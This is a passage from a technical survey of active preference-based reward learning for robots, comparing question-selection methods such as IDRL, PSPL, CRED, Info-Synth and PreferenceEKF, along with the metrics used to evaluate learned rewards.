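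In their example, a robot on a grid has four steps to collect food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. The grid holds a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn, and the robot can ask for a rating of each. Two routes might be best. Both include the cherry and leave out the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A program designed to learn the whole reward would ask about all four.

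IDRL first draws rewards from the belief and finds a good policy for each one, a procedure known as *Thompson sampling*. Among these candidates, it picks the two policies π₁ and π₂ whose difference in expected return is most uncertain. It then asks the question with the highest information gain about that difference:

I( G(π₁) − G(π₂) ; answer )

Here G(π) is the expected return of policy π. With a Gaussian belief about the reward, the best question leaves the difference in return with the smallest variance. Suppose one route collects the apple and the other the corn, and the program's estimates of their values are independent, each with a variance of 1. The difference in return then has a variance of 2. An exact rating of the apple lowers this to 1, and an exact rating of the corn then lowers it to 0. A rating of the cherry leaves it at 2, because the cherry adds the same amount to both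 returns.

Lindner and colleagues considered asking for information about which policy is best, as MPES does for options. They rejected this because the program would need a probability for every possible policy, and because knowing which policy is best matters little when the leading ones have similar returns. Once the person has picked A over C, for example, finding out whether A or B is best provides a full bit of information but only 0.5 points of return. IDRL accounts for how much return is at stake by picking the two policies whose difference in return has the largest variance. In that example, the variance is 0.7 for A and B, 76 for B and C, and 78 for A and C, so the program would begin with A and C.

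Finding the candidates takes a lot of computing time. In two simulated tasks where a robot moved along a corridor, IDRL took about 40 hours, against two or three for simpler methods. Finding the candidates only once, at the start, cut this to between 10 and 20 hours but led to worse final policies. With old candidates, the program may also waste questions on the return of a policy that earlier answers have already ruled out as the best. For neural-network rewards, Lindner and colleagues kept training three candidate policies alongside the main one, which made the method take about four times as long as the alternatives. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how the cost of computing compares with the cost of people's time.

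### Two draws from the belief

The PSPL algorithm in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) chooses questions by random sampling, without scoring them. It keeps one probability distribution over rewards and another over how the environment responds to actions. It independently draws two pairs, each with a reward and an environment model, and computes the best policy for each pair. It then runs each policy once and asks the person which run was better. At the end it returns the policy that is best under the most probable reward and environment model. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had already described a method that compares two policies drawn in this way.

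The goal is *best-policy identification*, which means only the final policy counts, even if the person has to watch some poor behaviour along the way.

PSPL needs only two optimisations per question, but it wastes some questions. In the example with three rewards, the chance that both draws are the same reward, so that the person sees the same trajectory twice, is one in three. The chance that the question is about A and B is two in nine. The first question therefore compares C with A or B less than half the time, while the other methods in this section would all begin with a question about C.

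PSPL can also start from existing comparisons. Agnihotri and colleagues describe the person who made them with two numbers. One is the familiar β, which is low if the person answers carelessly. The other, λ, is low if the person has a mistaken idea of the true reward. Repeating a question averages out carelessness, but a misinformed person will be wrong in the same way each time. PSPL found better policies when it was given a measure of the person's competence.

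Agnihotri and colleagues prove an upper bound on the regret of the final policy, and say it is the first of its kind for learning from preferences. The bound falls roughly as the inverse square root of the number of questions, but it is too loose to show how many questions a designer needs. Suppose a small problem has ten states, four actions and ten steps, and the earlier comparisons leave a 10% chance of a policy that isn't nearly optimal. After 1,000 questions, the bound at 85% confidence is about 17, although no policy in this problem can have a regret above 10.

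They also explain why they don't use questions to estimate the reward itself. They argue that choosing each question to improve a reward model isn't practical, because developers of language models usually collect preferences in large batches. This argument is weak when applied to PSPL, which also updates its beliefs after every answer.

### A reward for one best trajectory

All these methods save questions by leaving parts of the reward unknown. If moving a wall in Lindner and colleagues' grid lets the robot reach the pear, the robot won't know whether the pear is worth collecting. Ellis and colleagues argue that the reason to have a reward function is to be able to compare any two trajectories. Lindner and colleagues partly agree. They learn a reward instead of a policy because policies carry over poorly to new environments, but they admit that IDRL may not be the best way to learn a reward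 that carries over well.

Wilde and colleagues offer some evidence that good behaviour in one scene carries over to others. They generated random estimates of simulated drivers' weights and measured the regret of each estimate in one traffic scene and in five others, where the second car started somewhere else. The correlation between the two regrets was 0.92, while the correlation between the error in the weights and the regret in the new scenes was only 0.28. However, these estimates were random, so the experiment doesn't show how well a reward carries over when the program has asked only about the best trajectories. There was also no correlation for the robot moving around a building. Each of its features described a particular area, so doing well on one route revealed little about the areas on another.

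Lindner and colleagues suggest choosing questions that lead to good policies across a range of environments. The pear's value would then matter if the robot could reach the pear in some of those environments. But the designer would have to say which environments are likely, and the program would have to find a good policy for every candidate reward in each one.

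## The case for keeping information gain and improving what surrounds it

A program with a good acquisition function can still ask useless questions if its belief is wrong, if it misjudges how people answer, or if the scene doesn't allow any informative comparison. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 keep information gain and improve these other parts. These papers don't argue against behavioural equivalence, so the support for keeping information gain comes from the results they get without using behavioural equivalence.

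### Correcting the initial belief

The program built by Merker and colleagues starts with demonstrations, in which people may neglect features that matter. If someone teaching the coffee robot pays no attention to its distance from people, a program that treats every movement as deliberate will infer, with unwarranted confidence, that the teacher hardly cares about that distance.

The program therefore has to identify which features to distrust. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, had already developed a way to detect neglected features from the demonstrations. To detect irrelevant features, the program gives a language model (GPT-5.2) a description of the task and asks it ten times whether a typical person would consider the feature necessary. If most of the answers are no, the program treats the feature as irrelevant.

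The program then fits a Gaussian to the belief from the demonstrations and edits it. The result is the *informed prior*, the belief with which the program starts asking questions. The table shows what happens to each weight. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a high precision means a confident belief.

| How the demonstrations treated the feature | Mean of its weight | Precision of its weight |
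|---|---|---|
| Taught it well | unchanged | unchanged |
| Neglected it | 0 | 0, so all values are equally likely |
| It is irrelevant to the task | 0 | c × τ |

Here τ is the median precision of the well-taught features, and c is the share of the language model's ten answers that called the feature irrelevant. The acquisition function stays the same, but questions about the neglected features now have the highest information gain because the belief is widest for those features.

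Suppose the demonstrations suggest a weight of 0.6 for distance to the laptop and 0.05 for distance to the person, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The program works out that the person neglected distance to the person, so it makes every value of that weight from −0.8 to 0.8 equally likely, which is the full range allowed by the cap on the length of the weight vector. A question comparing two trajectories that differ only by 5 in distance to the person has an information gain of 0.04 bits before this edit and 0.45 bits after it. If the person picks the trajectory with more clearance, the estimated weight rises from 0.05 to only 0.07 under the old belief, but from 0 to 0.33 under the new one.

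Merker and colleagues tested the informed prior on two simulated tasks, in which a robot arm carried a cup past a laptop or a utensil past a stove. Each task had four features that mattered and four that didn't, such as the distance to an apple or a sponge. Across 20 cases, the simulated demonstrator neglected each possible combination of one or two important features. The researchers measured the average true reward of the 20 test trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest.

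With the informed prior, this average was 13.0% higher than with the standard initial belief after five questions, and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest difference was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove task, when the demonstrator had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them. Shrinking only the irrelevant weights gave a smaller improvement, so much of the gain probably came from discarding misleading evidence about neglected features. Fitting a Gaussian without editing it made the results worse, so the Gaussian itself did not help.

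The Targeted baseline is relevant to the choice of acquisition function because it keeps the uncorrected belief but scores each question only by its information gain about the neglected weights. The informed prior learned faster than this baseline too. The example above suggests that this is because an answer about clearance barely moves the estimate under the old belief, whichever rule picked the question. The rule of Ellis and colleagues would have the same problem if it started from that belief. But the comparison doesn't test their rule, since Targeted aims at particular weights rather than behaviour. The informed prior also corrects the irrelevant weights, which Targeted leaves alone.

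### A different way to say what is relevant

The informed prior gives the program information about which features are relevant, which plain information gain lacks. If the designer wrote in the task description that the house had no laptop, the language model would probably label distance to the laptop irrelevant. The program would then have little reason to ask about it, as it would under an equivalence target.

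However, the two methods leave the program with different beliefs. An equivalence target leaves the laptop's weight unknown, while the informed prior sets it close to zero, which amounts to assuming that the person doesn't care about laptops. If somebody later brings a laptop home, a program that used an equivalence target can detect that it needs to ask more questions. A program that used the informed prior may register no uncertainty and let the robot carry coffee over the keyboard.

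This kind of mistake is more likely because the language model is instructed to label a feature irrelevant if it is unclear whether the feature would meaningfully affect behaviour. When a feature that matters gets this label, questions about it look uninformative and the program may not ask them. The opposite mistake is easier to repair. Merker and colleagues found that when the program wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected, it threw away good evidence and started with a worse reward, but it could relearn the weight from the answers.

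The informed prior also works only at the level of whole features. Unlike an equivalence target, it can't express that a designer needs the ranking of trajectories but not the sizes of the gaps between them, or that two trajectories are so close in return that it doesn't matter which is better.

A designer could combine the informed prior with Ellis and colleagues' score, because the score needs only a sample of weight vectors from the belief, which the program could draw from that prior. The program would first correct the evidence from the demonstrations, then use the equivalence target to decide which remaining uncertainties matter. Merker and colleagues did not test the informed prior with a different acquisition function.

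### Telling people what to look at

The same diagnosis can help the person answer. Before a question about clearance, the program can explain that it is uncertain about distance to the person and ask them to focus on that. Merker and colleagues change the answer model to match, by giving each feature its own β:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ βₗ wₗ (Φₗ(A) − Φₗ(B))))

The sum runs over the features l. Every βₗ has the same positive value by default, but an explanation sets βₗ to zero for all features except the neglected ones. A pair that differs only in distance to the laptop then has no information gain, because the program computes the gain as if the person will ignore that difference.

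Twelve people tried the system in the simulated coffee task, with and without the informed prior and with and without explanations. In each of the four conditions, they answered ten questions about a robot whose simulated teacher had neglected the laptop and ten about one whose teacher had neglected the person. The informed prior and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward. They were about equally useful alone, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects.

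Participants also found the questions easier with explanations. Their average workload rating fell from about 25 to about 17 on a scale from 0 to 100, while the informed prior made no difference. But they didn't significantly prefer the conditions with explanations. One participant wasn't sure how much priority the named feature should have over the others, and another liked balancing the features personally. The study gave the program the correct list of neglected features, so it doesn't show how well the method works when the diagnosis is wrong.

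In the simulations, explanations could slow learning after the first few questions. An answer about clearance alone doesn't show how much the person cares about clearance relative to distance to the laptop. But as these answers accumulate, the program becomes more confident that the weight on clearance is large. The length of the weight vector can't exceed 1, so the other weights have to shrink. If the weight on clearance reaches 0.9, for example, the weight on distance to the laptop can't be above 0.44, even if the person cares about both equally. When the demonstrator had neglected one feature, performance with explanations peaked early and then declined. With two neglected features, it stayed close to performance without explanations.

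Adding explanations to the standard initial belief helped in Merker and colleagues' study with people, but in simulation the results levelled off below those without explanations. One likely reason for the difference is that the simulated people attended perfectly to every feature when they had no explanation, so an explanation could only remove information from their answers. Real people may overlook a feature unless someone points it out. An explanation that covers more features as the program learns might keep the early benefit without the later loss, but the researchers leave that for future work.

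They also used the learned rewards on a real robot arm that had to keep a knife away from a cat. When the simulated teacher had neglected distance to the cat, the robot carried the knife much closer to the cat after ten questions with the standard initial belief than it did with the informed prior. When the neglected feature was the direction of the blade, even random questions worked about equally well, because the trajectories in the pool varied widely in direction and useful comparisons were easy to find.

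### Pairs that people can't compare

Nadagouda and colleagues change the answer model for a different reason, which is to steer the program away from pairs that are too similar or too different. Let D_A and D_B be the squared distances of A and B from the person's ideal point, so that the person tends to prefer the item with the smaller distance. The new formula is

P(A over B) = Λ( (D_B − D_A) / (σ₀ √(D_A² + D_B²)) )

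where Λ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) and σ₀ sets how noisy the answers are. The usual formula only multiplies the difference D_B − D_A by a constant. The new one also divides by a number that grows as the items get further from the ideal.

The table shows the effect when the person's ideal is 1 unit from the midpoint between A and B, on A's side. The usual formula uses a constant of 1, and the new one uses σ₀ = 0.3.

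| Distance of each item from the midpoint | Probability of picking A, usual formula | Probability of picking A, new formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The new formula depends only on the ratio of D_A to D_B, so it doesn't penalise every pair of very different items. It predicts the most reliable answer when one item is exactly the person's ideal, however far away the other is. If people lack a common basis for comparing any two very different items, the formula captures this only when neither item is close to the ideal.

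With this model, too, the program can calculate a good pair directly. If its belief about the person's ideal point is Gaussian, centring the pair on the mean of that belief raises its uncertainty about the answer to the maximum of 1 bit. The program then only has to choose the centred pair that would make the person hesitate least.

The two items therefore lie along the widest direction of the belief (the principal eigenvector of its covariance matrix), where the person's ideal is likely to be clearly closer to one item than to the other. A one-dimensional search then finds the best distance between them. As a rough guide, each should lie √V from the centre, where V is the total variance of the belief. If the variance is 4 in one direction and 1 in another, the items lie along the first direction, each about 2.2 from the centre. The items move closer together as the program learns.

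In tests with simulated people in a four-dimensional space, this method, Info-Synth, located the ideal point more accurately than random pairs. It beat an earlier synthesis method when answers were noisy, but the two did about equally well when there was almost no noise. Nadagouda and colleagues admit that the comparison is imperfect, because the earlier method assumes a different answer model.

They also tested the method on real preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, using data from three users who had each made between 837 and 1,874 comparisons. A language model converted each post and summary into a list of numbers, which the researchers reduced to 128. The program calculated the ideal pair, then computed the exact information gain for only the 60% or 20% of real pairs closest to it. It predicted the users' preferences about as accurately as a program that scored every pair, and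 it chose each question much faster, though with the 20% filter it needed slightly more questions to reach the same accuracy. This is evidence for the faster search, but it doesn't show that the new formula describes people better than the usual one, because the test compared ways of finding a pair and not answer models.

A third test involved tuning a simulated wheeled robot to follow a curved path. The controller's three settings determined how strongly the robot corrected errors in its position along the path, its position across the path and its heading. An automatic judge compared pairs of settings and favoured the one that kept the robot closer to the path. Info-Synth had the lowest tracking error in every experiment, although choosing from a pool by information gain sometimes came close. The judge's answers became more reliable as the difference in tracking error grew, so this test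 didn't include the unreliable answers about pairs of very different options that the new model is meant to handle. Info-Synth's advantage more likely came from being able to construct any pair of settings.

Unlike the informed prior, Info-Synth has no information about relevance. It separates items along the widest direction of the belief, whether or not that direction affects anything the designer cares about. Synthesis could waste even more questions. If the designer only needs to rank 100 existing summaries, many nearby ideal points will give the same ranking. Few comparisons between those summaries separate such points, but a program that can construct new items can keep asking questions that do.

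The answer model is easy to combine with an equivalence target. Nadagouda and colleagues say that it works with any active learning algorithm, and Ellis and colleagues' score takes the probability of each answer as an input. The shortcut for finding the pair is harder to combine, because it comes from maximising information about the whole ideal point. A designer could perhaps measure the width of the belief only in directions that affect the target domain, but that would need a new derivation.

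### Designing the scene

Sometimes the scene prevents a good question. If there is no laptop on the desk, for example, no two trajectories can differ in their distance to it. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) presents CRED, a two-level method that lets the program change the scene as well as the trajectories.

For a given scene, the program draws weight vectors from the belief and keeps a subset that point in very different directions. It finds the best trajectory for each one, as if that vector were the true reward. Then it computes the information gain of every pair of these trajectories and keeps the pair with the highest gain.

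An outer search looks for the scene whose best pair has the highest information gain. Trying every scene would take too long, so the program fits a Gaussian process to the scores of the scenes it has tried. It next tries the scene with the highest value of

μ(θ) + κσ(θ)

where θ describes the scene, μ is its predicted score, σ is the uncertainty of that prediction and κ sets how much the program favours unfamiliar scenes. The person finally sees the best pair in the best scene that the search has found.

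Tung and colleagues tested CRED with ten simulated users on two navigation tasks. In the first, the program learned in one layout of a 15 × 15 grid of brick, gravel, sand and grass, and the researchers tested the learned reward in three other layouts. In the second, the program learned on a made-up network of 12 streets and then planned delivery routes on a real street map. The table shows how much return the robot lost in the test environments compared with a robot acting on the true reward, and how often the two chose the same action.

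| Method | Return lost, grid | Same action, grid | Return lost, streets | Same action, streets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain over random trajectories | 4.43% | 92% | 0.33% | 99% |
| Best trajectories for sampled rewards, fixed scene | 4.54% | 92% | 1.72% | 98% |
| Best trajectory for the average reward, with random deviations, designed scenes | 4.77% | 92% | 3.49% | 97% |
| CRED | 0.70% | 98% | 0.01% | 100% |

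CRED reduced the loss by 84% on the grid and by 97% on the streets, compared with the best baseline. The 97% reduction is small in absolute terms, because the baseline was losing only a third of one percent. The researchers report a statistically significant advantage over every baseline for the grid but not for the streets. Used alone, each half of the method did about as well as random trajectories on the grid and worse than them on the streets.

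These results measure behaviour in new environments, so they support the argument that learning the weights broadly helps when a reward has to transfer. But CRED used many scenes during learning, while the baseline with random trajectories used only one. The expanded paper, *CRED*, therefore adds baselines that also compare trajectories in randomly chosen scenes. In three simulated tasks, CRED learned more accurate rewards than all of these baselines, except that in navigation one of them, information gain over random trajectories in random scenes, was competitive. Some of the benefit thus comes from the variety of scenes, which doesn't always require an elaborate search.

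Random trajectories may not reach the goal, so they can be hard for people to judge. In the same paper, 25 people answered six questions per task for each of three methods, and they rated CRED's questions as easier than those about random trajectories in random scenes. When a robot carried a cup across a table, the median correlation between the learned and true rewards was 0.97 for CRED and 0.75 for the random method. For delivery routes, it was 0.78 for CRED and 0.57 for the random method, and only this second difference was statistically significant. The researchers had told participants which behaviour to prefer, such as avoiding electronics, so the study tested whether the program could recover an assigned preference rather than one they already held.

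In the first half of CRED, as with maximum regret, each trajectory in a pair is the best one for some plausible reward. If a weight makes no difference to the best trajectory in the current scene, the candidates won't differ because of it and the program won't ask about it. The second half removes this restriction by designing the scene. In a house without a laptop, it can put one on the desk because the resulting question would be informative, but that question is wasted if the house will never have a laptop.

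A designer could prevent the waste by allowing only scenes that the robot is likely to encounter. This is a simple way to account for the target domain, but it rules out artificial scenes that reveal a relevant preference more clearly than ordinary ones. To keep those scenes, the designer could replace information gain with expected agreement and take the test pairs for f from the real house. The program could still rearrange the desk to ask about the height of the cup, but adding a laptop to ask about laptops would have no benefit. *CRED* describes its framework as general enough for other objectives, although all its experiments use information gain. Replacing the objective would add little to the computing time, most of which is already spent finding the best trajectory for each sampled reward in each scene.

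## How the methods compare on robot tasks

Researchers have compared these rules mostly on simulated robots, because in simulation they know the true reward and can measure progress against it. But studies use different measures, and a rule that ranks first on error in the reward weights can rank last on how much return the robot loses.

### What to measure

The simplest measure is the cosine of the angle between the learned weights and the true ones, which Bıyık and colleagues used to compare information gain with volume removal. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) compares it with two other measures. The cosine shows directly how well the program has learned a person's reward, but weights that are somewhat wrong can still lead the robot to the best trajectory. *Relative reward* accounts for this by taking the true return of the trajectory that is best under the learned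 weights and dividing it by the highest true return available. The shortfall is the regret. The main weakness of relative reward is that it applies only to the scenes in which the researchers ran the robot.

Both measures require the true weights, which nobody has for a real person. *Held-out log-likelihood* can be computed without them. The researchers set aside some of the person's comparisons, let the program learn from the rest, and average the logarithm of the probability that the learned reward gives to each answer they set aside. With natural logarithms, a program that gives every actual answer a probability of 0.9 scores −0.11, and one that gives every answer a probability of 0.5 scores −0.69. The score can't be converted into return, so it is more useful for comparing methods than for deciding whether a reward is good enough to use.

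The EPIC distance compares two rewards step by step, without training a robot on either. Wulfe and colleagues describe two situations in which this helps. A team may want to choose between learning algorithms when running the robot is dangerous and training sometimes fails, so a poor return could come from the training rather than the reward. Or the team may retrain a reward that already works in deployment and want to check that it hasn't changed too much. However, measuring a learned reward's error with EPIC requires the true reward. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) objects that people learn rewards when they can't write down the true one, so EPIC by itself reveals little about a reward's real-world accuracy.

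The measures can give different results, as a small example shows. Suppose a person's true weights are 0.6 for clearance and 0.8 for speed. One program has learned (0.8, 0.6), and another, which ignores clearance, has learned (0, 1). The robot has to choose between trajectories with summed features (5, 0) and (0, 5) in the kitchen, and between (5, 1) and (0, 3) in the hall.

| Yardstick | Learned (0.8, 0.6) | Learned (0, 1) |
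|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the true weights | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Regret in the kitchen | 1.0 | 0 |
| Regret in the hall | 0 | 1.4 |
| Average log-likelihood of the better trajectory, both rooms | −0.69 | −1.07 |
| Pearson distance between learned and true returns, all four trajectories | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The first program performs best on every measure except regret in the kitchen task, where it loses a quarter of the available return. Its log-likelihood is also no better than chance, despite a cosine similarity of 0.96.

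A high cosine is less reassuring than it looks. If θ is the angle between the learned and true weights, the true weights have length 1, and the features of two trajectories differ by a vector of length D, then choosing between them with the learned weights can cost the robot up to

D sin θ

The robot can lose 0.31D at a cosine of 0.95 and still 0.14D at 0.99, but only if a scene contains such a pair.

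In *Do We Use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2022) reviewed the measures that human-robot interaction researchers use and found that most fall into two classes. They showed, with a worst-case analysis and several examples, that both classes can fail to indicate how good the robot's learned behaviour is. A simulation result may therefore be a poor guide to a real robot even if the simulated people answer realistically.

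Measuring the return of a trained policy can also mislead, because researchers often test the policy they trained alongside the reward. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) shows that the same reward can fail when used to train a new policy from scratch, and that the severity depends on the design of the reward model and the mix of trajectories in the data. The paper calls for more tests that retrain the policy. Log-likelihood can miss a similar problem. In *Causal Confusion And Reward Misidentification In Preference-based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and Erickson (2022) found rewards that made almost no errors on held-out comparisons but failed in situations unlike the training data.

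The choice of measure also affects how large an improvement looks. On Tung and colleagues' grid, CRED cut the lost return by 84%, while the share of actions that matched the true reward rose by six percentage points.

### Ellis and colleagues' tests

Ellis and colleagues predicted that a program would do best on a given yardstick if it also used that yardstick as f when choosing its questions. They first tested this without a robot, representing each trajectory as a list of 15 features and the reward as a weighted sum of them. In the source domain, they drew every feature from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In the target domain, they drew five features the same way, but the other ten were very close to either +1 or −1, with equal probability. They generated 50 sets of true weights and had each program learn them by asking a simulated person about source trajectories.

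The log-likelihood and ρ-projection versions of the new rule both significantly outperformed information gain on both corresponding measures. Each version also came first on its own measure, as predicted. The results on the other version's measure are better evidence, because a rule should do well on the quantity it is designed to improve. The researchers left out EPIC because it needs the reward for each step, and these trajectories had no steps.

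Unlike in the house without a laptop, all 15 weights still matter in the target domain. On average they matter about as much as in the source domain, because a feature that is +1 or −1 with equal probability has the same mean of 0 and variance of 1 as before. The pattern of differences between trajectories does change. In a random pair from the target domain, each of the ten features is almost identical in both trajectories half the time and differs by about 2 otherwise. The advantage over information gain can't have come from ignoring irrelevant features, because there weren't any.

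The second test used Assistive Gym, a simulator for robots that help people with physical care. A robot arm has to bring a spoon to the right position to feed a patient, but that position is unknown. The researchers imagined a team that can ask questions using a Sawyer arm but wants to use the learned reward on a Jaco arm, made by a different company. They drew 20 goal positions at random. The reward was minus the distance from the end of the arm to the goal, so it was not a weighted sum of the unknown parameters, which were the goal's coordinates. Across 100 runs, the log-likelihood, EPIC and ρ-projection versions all outperformed information gain on all three measures.

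None of these metrics measures the return of the robot's behaviour. In the feeding task, an error in the parameters should translate almost directly into an error in behaviour. If the learned goal is 5 centimetres off and the Jaco arm can reach it, the spoon ends up 5 centimetres from where it should be. Ellis and colleagues don't report this distance. Their results show that the learned reward matched the true one more closely on trajectories, but not how much the robot's feeding would have improved.

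The paper's introduction says its method outperforms the state of the art by up to 85% in learning rewards that transfer well to new domains. It doesn't specify the task, measure or number of questions, and the paper's discussion of the results contains no percentages. Without knowing the measure, the number is hard to interpret. If 85% is a reduction in the size of an average log-likelihood, for example from −0.20 to −0.03, the typical probability of a correct prediction rises from 82% to 97%. If it is a reduction in the ρ-projection distance, it could come entirely from a better estimate of the reward's scale, without changing how the reward ranks any two trajectories.

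All the answers were simulated with the Bradley-Terry formula, and they agreed with the true reward about 95% of the time. The size of the advantage could change with real people, who may be less consistent or make mistakes that follow another pattern.

Ellis and colleagues compared their rule only with information gain in both tests. They didn't compare it with random questions, maximum regret or IDRL, the information-directed method of Lindner and colleagues. They object that maximum regret requires finding the best trajectory for any reward, but that would have been fairly easy here. In the synthetic test, it only means finding the largest weighted sum in a list, and in the feeding task the arm only has to move to the goal. The lack of random questions is a more serious gap, because without them we can't tell whether the new rule selects unusually good questions or information gain selects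 bad ones when the domain changes.

### Maximum regret and IDRL against entropy

Maximum regret and the method of Lindner and colleagues have both done better than rules that try to reduce uncertainty about the whole reward, when judged by the robot's resulting behaviour. In simulation, Wilde and colleagues found better solutions with maximum regret than with earlier methods after the same number of questions. Ellis and colleagues accept this result and explain that many different weights can share one best trajectory. Lindner and colleagues reported equally good or better policies from significantly fewer questions.

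The earlier choice between a height question and a laptop question shows how this can happen. In a house without a laptop, two rewards that differ only with respect to the laptop have the same best trajectory, so their mutual regret is zero. The maximum-regret rule therefore selects the height question, while information gain selects the laptop question.

| First question | Fall in entropy | Chance of choosing the wrong height | Expected regret |
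|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop (information gain) | 0.71 bits | 50% | 0.70 |
| Height (maximum regret) | 0.28 bits | 20% | 0.28 |

The regret values are based on a loss of 1.39 for choosing the wrong height, which is the gap in return between the two motions in the height question. Each rule scores better on the measure it optimizes, and the second is the better choice for a designer who wants a good trajectory. Its advantage could disappear if all the weights affected the best trajectory equally.

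As in this example, researchers have judged each method in published comparisons by the kind of loss it was designed to reduce. That is a fair test for someone who wants only good behaviour, but it provides little evidence of whether the learned reward can rank the rest of the trajectories, as Ellis and colleagues want it to.

Part of maximum regret's advantage may also come from its questions being easier to answer reliably. Comparing methods by the number of questions they ask leaves out computing time, which is much longer for IDRL than for simpler methods.

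### Neural networks: a better belief or better questions

When the reward is a neural network, the program has to approximate its belief about the reward before it can score any question, and a poor approximation can lead it to choose poor questions even with a good selection rule. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, by Yutai Zhou and Erdem Bıyık, presents PreferenceEKF, which keeps the belief in a small part of the network's parameter space.

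The program first trains a network on eight answers and saves 200 snapshots of its parameters along the way. From these it calculates 200 directions in which the parameters varied during training, and from then on it lets them move only along those directions:

θ = Az + θ*

Here θ* is the last snapshot, the columns of A are the directions, and the 200 numbers in z set how far to move along each. The belief is a Gaussian over z, which an *extended Kalman filter* updates after each answer. The filter replaces the curved Bradley-Terry formula with a straight line near the current best guess, which makes the update a short calculation. It uses only the newest answer instead of retraining on all of them.

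For a simulated running robot with 17 sensor readings, the network in these experiments has about 5,400 parameters. A Gaussian over all of them would need a covariance matrix with 29 million entries, while a Gaussian over z needs only 40,000. The program can then draw 100 networks from the belief and score each question with Bıyık and colleagues' usual formula for information gain.

Zhou and Bıyık tested PreferenceEKF on 12 tasks from D4RL, a widely used collection of recorded behaviour that includes running and hopping robots, a robot hand twirling a pen, and a ball moving through mazes. Each program chose 60 pairs of 50-step clips from a pool of 150,000 pairs for a simulated person to compare. The simulated person gave the wrong answer 5–15% of the time. The researchers repeated each test 12 times and measured log-likelihood on 3,000 held-out pairs.

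The comparison covers PreferenceEKF and four other ways to approximate the belief. An ensemble trains five separate networks. Dropout makes many versions of one network by randomly switching off parts of it. The Laplace method fits a Gaussian around the trained network. LLMCMC draws random samples for the network's final layer only.

Zhou and Bıyık report that information gain was the only rule with which all five methods did at least as well as with random questions. One alternative rule picked the pair on which the sampled networks disagreed most, and the other picked the pair whose answer was hardest to predict. The results for information gain were more mixed in their statistical tests. The table shows the average improvement in log-likelihood over random questions, taken over the whole learning curve and rescaled.

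| Method for approximating the belief | Improvement from information gain | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| LLMCMC | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Choosing questions by information gain helped the ensemble a lot but raised PreferenceEKF's score by only 0.01. When both used information gain, PreferenceEKF beat the ensemble by 0.05, so it would have beaten that ensemble by about 0.04 even with random questions. In this experiment, a designer with an ensemble would have gained from choosing questions well, and could have gained more by changing how the program represents its belief. The change would also have saved time, because PreferenceEKF ran roughly five times as fast as the ensemble. With active questions, PreferenceEKF took 12 minutes, compared with 13 hours for LLMCMC,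 which predicted answers about as well.

When Zhou and Bıyık used comparisons collected from many people online, the advantage of active questions over random ones disappeared, and none of the methods predicted the answers well. They suspect that the people disagreed with each other, which a belief centred on one reward can't represent. This is plausible, but they didn't test it on answers from just one person.

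Zhou and Bıyık then used the learned rewards to train policies. For all the active methods, the policies had similar returns, equal to or slightly below those of policies trained on the true reward. The clear differences in log-likelihood had almost no effect on behaviour. Zhou and Bıyık say that other researchers have seen this too, and they don't claim that their method leads to better policies.

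### When training hardly uses the reward

One reason could be that the researchers trained the policies with *offline reinforcement learning*, in which the program learns from recorded behaviour and never tries anything out. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) tested how much the reward matters in this kind of training by replacing every reward in 17 D4RL datasets with zero or with the dataset's average reward.

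On many of the datasets, replacing the true reward with a constant or with zeros made little difference. For one running-robot dataset, training with the true reward gave a return of 4,096, compared with 3,984 for the constant reward and 3,898 for zeros. A robot acting at random got −286. For one hopping-robot dataset, the constant reward did slightly better than the true one, at 1,193 against 1,152.

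The training algorithm explains this. Shin and colleagues mainly used advantage-weighted regression, which imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those with better returns than expected. The weight is an exponential of the difference between the actual and the expected return. If every reward is zero, so is every difference, and every action gets a weight of e⁰ = 1. The robot then copies the data, which works well if the recorded behaviour was good. A constant reward can also carry information when some recordings end early. If the constant is positive, longer recordings have higher returns, so a hopping robot may learn not to fall over.

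This makes Zhou and Bıyık's similar policies hard to interpret. They used running, hopping and maze data from the same collection, and their training algorithm extracts its policy by the same weighted imitation. When they set all rewards to zero, the result was worse than with the true reward on most tasks. But where that gap is small, even a much better learned reward can improve the policy only slightly.

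To test rewards properly, Shin and colleagues selected five tasks on which uninformative rewards did clearly worse than the true reward. In the smaller maze, for example, the score fell from 104 with the true reward to 57 with a constant one. They then compared random questions with questions chosen by two active rules, using an ensemble to represent the belief. In the table, a policy trained with the true reward scores 100 and random behaviour scores 0.

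| Task | Random questions | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
| Running robot | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
| Kitchen tasks | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 |

In Shin and colleagues' scores, disagreement beat random questions on four of the five tasks, although they conclude that it did so on all five. Random questions won on the traffic task. Information gain beat random questions on three tasks. When the researchers replaced the ensemble with dropout, disagreement beat random questions only in the small maze, and information gain never did.

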